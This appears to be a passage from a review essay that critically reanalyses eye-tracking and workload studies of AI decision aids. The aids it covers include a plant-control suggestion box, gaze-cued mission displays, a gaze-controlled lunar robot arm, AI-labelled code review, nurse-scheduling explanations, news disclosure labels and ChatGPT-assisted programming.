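In the 2024 study by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, total NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly with and without the aid (p = 0.59), nor did mental demand (p = 0.38) or effort (p = 0.85). Only frustration was significantly lower with the aid (p = 0.04), and that difference would not be significant after correcting for tests on six subscales. These results don't support the paper's claim that the aid led to "a noticeable reduction in workload".

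The paper's other evidence is a lower heart rate in aided people, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05), and the comparison did not account for some people having slower hearts than others. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, later adjusted for each person's baseline, and the difference was no longer close to significant (p = 0.15). The claim therefore rests mainly on frustration, and a fairer summary would have been that the box may have made the work less frustrating.

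The experiment doesn't show that workload stayed the same either. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison between groups of 23 and 25 people would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The 2024 paper presents the scores in a bar chart without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large a reduction would be consistent with the data.

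### Two answers on situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each scenario, participants rated their own awareness using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, and none of its ten items differed significantly between the groups. During each scenario, the researchers asked three questions aloud and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Participants who had the aid scored significantly lower on the first and last questions.

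The first two questions were worded differently for the aided group. Amazu and colleagues list the questions for both groups:

| What the question was meant to test | Without the box | With the box |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the decision support system about? |
| Understanding | Why is the alarm on, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
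| Projection | What will change in the system now, and why? | The same question |

On the perception question, one group had to talk about the plant and the other about the box, so a difference in scores is weak evidence of who had noticed more. The projection question is a better test because everyone got the same one. People with the box still scored lower on it (p < 0.01), which is the best evidence in the experiment that they understood less about what would happen next. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers who scored the answers must have known who had the box.

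The self-ratings don't contradict this result. People can only report missing something if they know they missed it, and an operator who has just fixed a fault by following good advice has little reason to think they missed anything.

Abbas and colleagues also report that, within the aided group, people who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions tended to have better situation awareness. The changed wording affects this finding too, because two of the three questions asked about the suggestion, and people who had read it would naturally do better. Abbas and colleagues also contradict themselves about the overall result, writing in the abstract that situation awareness increased and in the discussion that the aided group had less of it.

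### Smaller pupils with the box

Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) report what looks like the strongest evidence of lower cognitive load. In their study of 41 participants, the aided group had smaller pupils during the first critical alarm, after adjustment for each person's pupil size before the alarm (p = 0.003). The researchers call this strong evidence of decreased cognitive load.

The difference in pupil size is probably smaller than the listed averages suggest. The paper describes its average pupil sizes for each scenario as adjusted for the baseline, and they are 0.19 to 0.33 mm smaller with the box. But the statistical test results imply an adjusted difference of only about 0.1 mm. Similarly, the listed average heart rates differ by 7 to 9 beats a minute, while the test results imply a difference of fewer than 2. The listed averages are probably unadjusted.

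The result is also less certain than the p-value suggests. The test has 84 degrees of freedom for error, so the researchers analysed the 91 recordings as if each came from a different person. The recordings came from at most 41 people, most of whom must have contributed two or three. If the correlation between recordings from the same person was 0.5 after the baseline adjustment, the p-value would rise to about 0.04. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 0.07. The effect might still be real, but the evidence would be borderline.

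Screen brightness could also explain a difference of 0.1 mm. *Comparing Two Control Room Intervention Procedure Formats* (Amazu, Demichela and colleagues, 2024) describes a small study from the same project, with the same simulator, in which four people had paper procedures and four had the same procedures on a screen. Compared with the baseline, pupils were 0.46 mm wider in the paper group and 0.51 mm narrower in the screen group. The researchers first took this as a sign that paper caused a higher workload, but then acknowledged that light from the screen could have narrowed the pupils.

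In the suggestion box experiment, both groups had their procedures on a screen, so any difference in light was probably much smaller than the difference between paper and a screen. But the effect to be explained is also only about a tenth as large. The baseline doesn't correct for the difference in light, because it comes from the period before the alarm, when people had less reason to look at either the box or the procedures.

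### Where the operators looked

The project's heat maps show that after a critical alarm, people with the suggestion box looked at it more than at the procedures. They also made longer fixations and shorter, slower saccades than people without the box. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more focused and deliberate work.

In the project's other eye-tracking paper, however, Amazu and colleagues list longer fixations and shorter saccades as signs of higher workload, and smaller pupils as a sign of lower workload. The aided group showed all three, so by that list its workload was both higher and lower than the other group's. A simpler explanation for the eye movements is the layout. The box puts the fault, the steps and the recommended value in one corner of the panel, so people have more text to read in one place and less distance to move their eyes between looks.

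To find out whether operators checked the advice, researchers could record, for each suggestion, whether the operator looked at the nitrogen flow, the tank pressure and the matching procedure before entering the value. This would be more useful than heat maps, which can't answer the question. The recordings may already contain this information, although the eye-tracking glasses took only 50 measurements a second and researchers would have to map each recording onto the screens.

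The heat maps show that trust ratings can differ from behaviour. Abbas and colleagues compared two people in the aided group, one who worked from the procedures and one who followed the AI's advice. The person who worked from the procedures failed the scenario but rated their trust in the AI higher. The researchers suggest that this person thought following the advice would have gone better, in which case the rating reflected regret more than reliance on the AI.

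### Cues for events that people miss

The plant researchers analysed gaze after the experiment, but a display can also use gaze during the task to point out something the person hasn't looked at. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested such a display with 25 people, mostly students with military training.

Each participant commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy travelling through hostile territory. Three simulated operators flew drones that searched for missiles, and the participant decided when to stop the convoy, change its route or reassign a drone. Three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display showed the information. An eye tracker below the main map recorded whether the participant looked at important events, such as the loss of a drone. The display added a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the participant hadn't looked at the relevant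 area within 3 seconds.

Everyone completed one mission with the cues and one without. The researchers scored each mission out of 100, with up to 50 points for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for speed and 15 for reporting late air strikes. Scores were higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the improvement depended on which mission came first. People who started without cues did much better in their second mission, while people who started with cues did about equally well in both.

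Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues help most once people know the task, and warn that the benefit may not extend to beginners. Practice is a simpler explanation. Suppose practice adds 5 points to the second mission and the cues add 5 points whenever they are on. People who start without cues then improve by 10 points, because they get both benefits in the second mission. People who start with cues gain 5 points from practice but lose 5 when the cues are turned off, so their score stays the same. This is roughly the pattern in the study, and it would mean that the cues helped beginners as much as people who had practiced.

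The eye-tracking results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It says that longer and more frequent fixations on critical areas went with worse performance. The results section instead compares the two conditions, and finds two significant differences, both for the bar showing the convoy's health:

| Convoy health bar | Without cues | With cues | p-value | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
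| Median fixation length | 336 ms | 301 ms | 0.012 | 0.52 |
| Median total fixation time | 19.0 s | 13.2 s | 0.046 | 0.41 |
| Median number of fixations | 54.5 | 45.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

An effect size r of about 0.5 is usually considered large. But these are three of 16 comparisons (four measures in four areas), and neither significant result would remain significant after a simple correction for that many tests. The number of fixations did not differ significantly, so the table doesn't support "more frequent". It also doesn't show that the people who looked longest did worst. The researchers suggest that people watched the bar more because their convoy was under attack, in which case poor performance caused the long looks.

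The study can't show whether the cues changed workload, because the researchers didn't ask participants to rate it. The closest measure was pupil size, which did not differ significantly in any area. Russo and colleagues' 24 drone pilots did complete the NASA-TLX, but that study did not compare aided and unaided conditions.

According to the paper, 88% of participants did not notice the cues. The researchers present this as a good result, since flashing warnings often annoy people, and suggest that the unnoticed information may still have influenced decisions. But in interviews, some participants described reading a message about a lost drone and then moving another drone to cover its area. Many participants may have seen the messages without realising that these were the cues being tested.

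An aid triggered by gaze also relies on the assumption that people take in what they look at. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, some people checked every necessary reading and still couldn't report what it showed. A commander who looked at a lost drone without taking it in would get no cue. A safer version could leave the cue on until the commander acts or acknowledges the event, though that would probably be more annoying. The aid also needs a working eye tracker. Jei and colleagues excluded the missions with cues for two of the 25 participants because they couldn't calibrate the tracker properly.

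### A robot arm that did lower the ratings

In *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 people pick up rocks with a simulated lunar robot arm. In one mode, participants steered the arm with a joystick. In the other, they looked at a rock and pressed a button to make the arm pick it up, then chose where to put it in the same way. NASA-TLX scores were sharply lower with gaze control than with the joystick.

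| | Joystick | Gaze and button |
|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 32.5 | 18.3 |
| Time per rock | 47.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Gaze shifts between main areas per minute | 50.0 | 27.7 |
| Successful placements in a small target area | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Average error in a small target area | 2.4 cm | 4.1 cm |

Results from a second task give some support to the lower ratings. In some trials, participants also had to respond to spoken alerts. The joystick mode already took longer, and the alerts slowed it by a larger percentage than the gaze mode, which suggests that steering left people with less spare capacity. The researchers found no difference between the modes in how quickly or accurately people answered the alerts.

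Gaze control involved less workload than the joystick but missed the small target twice as often. With the joystick, people could correct the arm's position until they released the rock, but with gaze they had to accept wherever the arm put it. The researchers recommend keeping manual control for precise work.

The difference from the plant is most likely due to how much work each system took over. The robot arm did the steering, which was most of the task, while the suggestion box only gave advice that the operator still had to read and act on by opening the right screen, changing the setting and watching the result. In Manzey and colleagues' space capsule simulation, too, workload fell most in the group whose aid carried out the repairs. The lower score therefore isn't evidence for gaze control itself. Choosing the rock with a mouse might have saved as much effort, but the study didn't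 test that.

Task length may also have mattered. Working faster shortened the robot arm task by more than half. A plant scenario lasted 15 to 18 minutes, so switching the valve 169 seconds sooner did not change most of the period that people rated.

The two studies also collected ratings differently. Each person in the robot study used both modes and rated them after all 12 trials. Comparing the modes makes a difference easier to express, but may also exaggerate it. Each person in the plant experiment used only one version of the panel. Sample size is a less convincing explanation, because with the same assumed standard deviation of 15 points, the plant experiment would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a 14-point fall like the robot study's. The box's effect on the ratings was therefore probably smaller than the robot arm's, though not necessarily zero.

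Aids that only give advice can still lower workload when finding the answer is most of the job. Abbas and colleagues summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students had to identify which procedure applied to a fault in a nuclear plant. With an aid, they made 25% fewer errors, took 25% less time and had a lower mental workload. In the formaldehyde plant, people had to find the right procedure and then bring the plant back under control.

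A follow-up in the formaldehyde plant could test this explanation. Each operator would work with the current box and with a version that changes the setting once they confirm it, and would rate their workload with each on the NASA-TLX. If scores fell only with the second version, the work of carrying out the advice would probably explain why the current box doesn't lower them. The study should also include some wrong suggestions, because bad advice is easier to accept when it takes only one click.

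## Studies of AI advice given as text, explanations or code

Unlike the short suggestions in the formaldehyde plant, a language model's advice can run to several paragraphs or a page of code, and people have to read it before they can judge it. Reading takes many fixations whether the text is good or bad, so eye-tracking measures that work for a box drawn on an X-ray can be misleading for text.

### Time per word

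Longer dwell time on a text can reflect its length rather than greater interest or difficulty. If an operator spends 12 seconds on a 40-word suggestion and 24 seconds on a 120-word suggestion about the same fault, dwell time doubles but time per word falls from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds. The operator either read the longer version faster or skipped some of it. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which covers people's eye movements as they read language-model responses, uses similar measures, such as total reading time for each word.

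Researchers can't tell fast reading from skipping by the average time per word. An operator who reads 80 of the 120 words at 0.3 seconds each and skips the other 40 averages 0.2 seconds per word, the same as one who reads all 120 at 0.2 seconds each. Researchers should therefore also report how much of the text the operator looked at. Counting lines is safer than counting words, because even careful readers normally skip many short words.

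### Areas that move with the text

When someone scrolls through an answer, an AOI fixed to the screen covers different sentences, so researchers need to attach AOIs to the content. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) used iTrace, a plug-in that lets programmers scroll, switch files and edit code during a recording. They write that their tracker can locate gaze on a single line of 10-point text. This is optimistic, because such a line spans only about a third of a degree from 70 cm away, which is less than an ordinary tracking error. AOIs that cover several lines are safer.

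If text appears gradually, each AOI also needs a start time. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) had 53 programmers read three short Java programs for up to 34 seconds each. One program was visible from the start, one appeared character by character, and one appeared in the order of its structure, with the outline of a loop before its contents. The researchers marked when each word became fully visible and matched fixations only to words already on the screen. They matched an average of 86.7% of fixations among the 44 people with usable recordings.

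When code appeared gradually, people made fewer, longer fixations and moved to the next line more often. Su and colleagues interpret this as more sustained focus. However, the display itself could produce this pattern, because people can't jump ahead to code that hasn't appeared and may keep looking at the last word while they wait for the next. The paper reports some of these differences as five or six standard deviations, which would be very large, but the figures fit the p-values as test statistics and so probably aren't effect sizes. Average comprehension scores were almost the same for the two gradual displays, at 5.00 and 4.93.

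In interviews, 60% of the programmers said they wait for real AI tools to finish generating code before reading it. Researchers should therefore analyse gaze during and after generation separately, because otherwise an assistant that writes slowly will seem to attract more attention.

### Longer looks at code labelled as AI-written

Studies of how programmers look at machine-written code began before today's assistants. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2020 experiment by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers who thought a machine had written the code looked less at the code and more at its tests. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that programmers who knew that code came from GitHub Copilot searched it more.

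Khojah and colleagues tested the effect of merely labelling code as AI-generated. They asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files, averaging 77 lines, for up to 10 minutes each. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, but people had written all the original code, to which the researchers had added some faults. Each passage had a label for some participants and none for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results. A 60 Hz tracker recorded gaze, and a plug-in matched it to the code.

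People looked longer at the labelled code, mainly in passages that took more than 20 seconds to review. The paper's figures for two passages imply roughly these times:

| | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| 6 lines with nested conditions | 15 s (2.5 s per line) | 20 s (3.3 s per line) |
| 25 lines | 25 s (1.0 s per line) | 40 s (1.6 s per line) |

Time per line is useful here because it shows that the shorter passage was harder going, which total time would hide.

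The label also contained the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used the prompt in their review. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to see whether they matched. The extra time could therefore come from distrust of AI or from having a description to check the code against. Testing a label without the prompt would help separate these explanations.

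Saccade length did not change, and the researchers concluded from this that people reviewed labelled code for longer but no more thoroughly. This doesn't follow, because someone who reads a passage twice makes saccades of about the same length as someone who reads it once. Scoring whether people found the faults would have been the best test of thoroughness, but the researchers chose not to do this. They didn't collect workload ratings either, so the study can't show whether the longer reviews felt harder.

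### Explanations and the evidence behind them

An explanation can help people check advice, but it can also draw their attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom managed or helped to manage a ward. An AI suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. Each participant worked both with and without a short explanation under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". They wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud.

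| Average fixation time | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions and explanations | 28 s | 42 s |
| List of broken rules | 11 s | 16 s |
| Shift plan | 124 s | 104 s |
| Total | 163 s | 162 s |

The extra 14 seconds on the suggestions come to just over 2 seconds per explanation, about long enough to read a few words. The drop in time on the shift plan is more interesting, since staff can see from the plan whether a change makes sense. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need to check the plan. Its share of looking time fell significantly, from a median of 71.2% to 63.5%, but the change in seconds was not reliable.

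People accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions either way, and their confidence hardly changed. These results don't show whether people checked too little, because the study didn't score the suggestions as right or wrong. Recording whether people looked at the affected shifts before accepting each change would have been more informative. The study measured trust and user experience but not workload.

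Studies without gaze data disagree about whether explanations protect people from bad advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, including wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Those who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best results of the four kinds of support. Perhaps explanations help more on such questions because people can check the reasoning against the text.

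People may not read the explanation at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) concluded, partly from how quickly people decided, that the vast majority did not read every explanation in detail. Eye tracking could test this directly and distinguish people who ignored an explanation from those who read it and were misled.

### A one-line label on the news

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, used a 120 Hz eye tracker and part of the NASA-TLX to study labels about the use of AI in news articles. The study examined reading rather than decision support, so participants received no advice and made no decision that could be right or wrong. It still shows that a short text about AI can affect gaze without affecting workload ratings.

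The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed data from 34, of whom 30 had usable gaze data. Everyone first read four articles without labels. One group then read eight articles with a one-line label, and the other read eight with a detailed label describing what the AI had done and how people had reviewed its work. The articles were 250 to 300 words long, and AI had either edited them or generated much of the text.

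Readers looked at the page for an average of 58.7 seconds with the one-line label, 49.5 with the detailed label and 53.5 with no label. Only the difference between the two labels was significant overall. Prajod and colleagues suggest that readers learn from a short label that AI was involved but not what it did, so they search the article for clues.

Time per word suggests another possibility. For the AI-edited articles, assuming a length of 275 words:

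| | No label | One-line label | Detailed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the label | 0 | 22 | 64 |
| Fixation time | 54.4 s | 60.7 s | 48.0 s |
| Fixation time per word | 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.14 s |

People with the one-line label spent about as long on each word as people without a label. The group with the detailed label was unusual because it had more to read but finished sooner. These readers may have skimmed the label, as some participants said people would, or they may have been faster readers, since different people saw the two labels. The researchers' explanation fits the lifestyle articles better, because the one-line label added 10.5 seconds there compared with no label, much more than it takes to read one sentence.

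The researchers measured gaze over the whole page, without a separate area of interest for the label, so they couldn't tell how long anyone looked at it. They also excluded six people who said they had missed the label in at least one session. The findings therefore apply to readers who notice such labels, and probably not to everyone who scrolls past one.

Workload ratings were nearly identical, at 9.2 without a label, 8.9 with a one-line label and 9.3 with a detailed label. Average pupil size also hardly changed, but the researchers didn't test the difference statistically. They concluded that labels impose no cognitive burden, but an equivalence test would be needed to support that conclusion.

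The workload score is the sum of three ratings on 10-point scales, for mental demand, effort and frustration. It can be compared between conditions in this study or with studies that used the same three questions and scales, but not with the average of 42 for published NASA-TLX scores, because the other three questions are missing. Even converting it to a 100-point scale is uncertain. A score of 9.2 out of 30 becomes 31 if the scales start at 0, but 23 if they start at 1, since the lowest possible total is then 3. The three-question version for fighter pilots isn't comparable either, because it includes time pressure instead of effort.

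### Relief or less checking?

If programmers report less effort with a language model, the model may have spared them tedious work, or they may have stopped checking what it wrote. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, collected many of the measures that might help distinguish these explanations. They had 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark write two Java programs from diagrams, one with ChatGPT and one without. Students had up to 20 minutes for each program and filled in the NASA-TLX after each one. The model was 4o-mini, which is much weaker than current assistants.

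The number and average length of fixations did not differ significantly with and without ChatGPT. A measure of electrical brain activity suggested lower mental load with ChatGPT on the first task but not on the second. On the second task, students with ChatGPT blinked more, which the researchers also interpret as a sign of lower load because people tend to blink less when reading something demanding.

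The blink result is weak. It compares different students, because half had ChatGPT on the second task and half didn't. There was no difference on the first task, and a direct test of whether ChatGPT's effect changed between tasks was not significant (p = 0.08 before correction for multiple tests). The software also counted any loss of the eye signal lasting 200 to 400 milliseconds as a blink, so it may have counted some quick glances at the keyboard.

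Even a reliable drop in load could mean either that ChatGPT took over tedious work or that students checked its output less. One result hints at less checking. In the middle of the task, more blinking tended to go with worse programs among students using ChatGPT, but with better programs among those working without it. Relief from tedious work would not obviously explain why students who blinked more wrote worse programs. But the researchers tested many relationships, and struggling students may have blinked more for some other reason.

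The NASA-TLX results don't settle the question either, because the researchers tested whether ratings matched the quality of the programs, not whether ratings fell with ChatGPT. Students who gave higher performance ratings tended to write better programs, which the researchers take as a sign that students judged themselves accurately. This interpretation holds only if the researchers reversed the usual scoring, in which a high number means poor performance.

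People can also be wrong about how much an assistant helps them. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards estimated that the tools had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge their time this much may also misjudge their effort.

Researchers could learn more from a task like this one by using eye tracking to record what share of the generated lines a student looked at before using the code, how long they spent on each line and whether they went back to the diagram. They could also plant faults in the code. If students reported less effort but still read the code, returned to the diagram and found as many faults as before, the assistant would have usefully reduced their workload. If they skipped most lines and missed more faults, the lower effort would be a warning sign. Average blink rate or pupil size can't separate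 these cases, because neither shows what the student looked at.

People also check more when the evidence is easier to reach. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people using an AI fact-checker engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the answer instead of behind a link. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* applies the same idea to chest X-rays, using gaze to see whether people look back at the image after reading the AI's text. A coding assistant could similarly place each block of code next to the part of the specification it implements. Programmers might then report slightly more effort, because they would have more to compare, but catch more of the assistant's mistakes.
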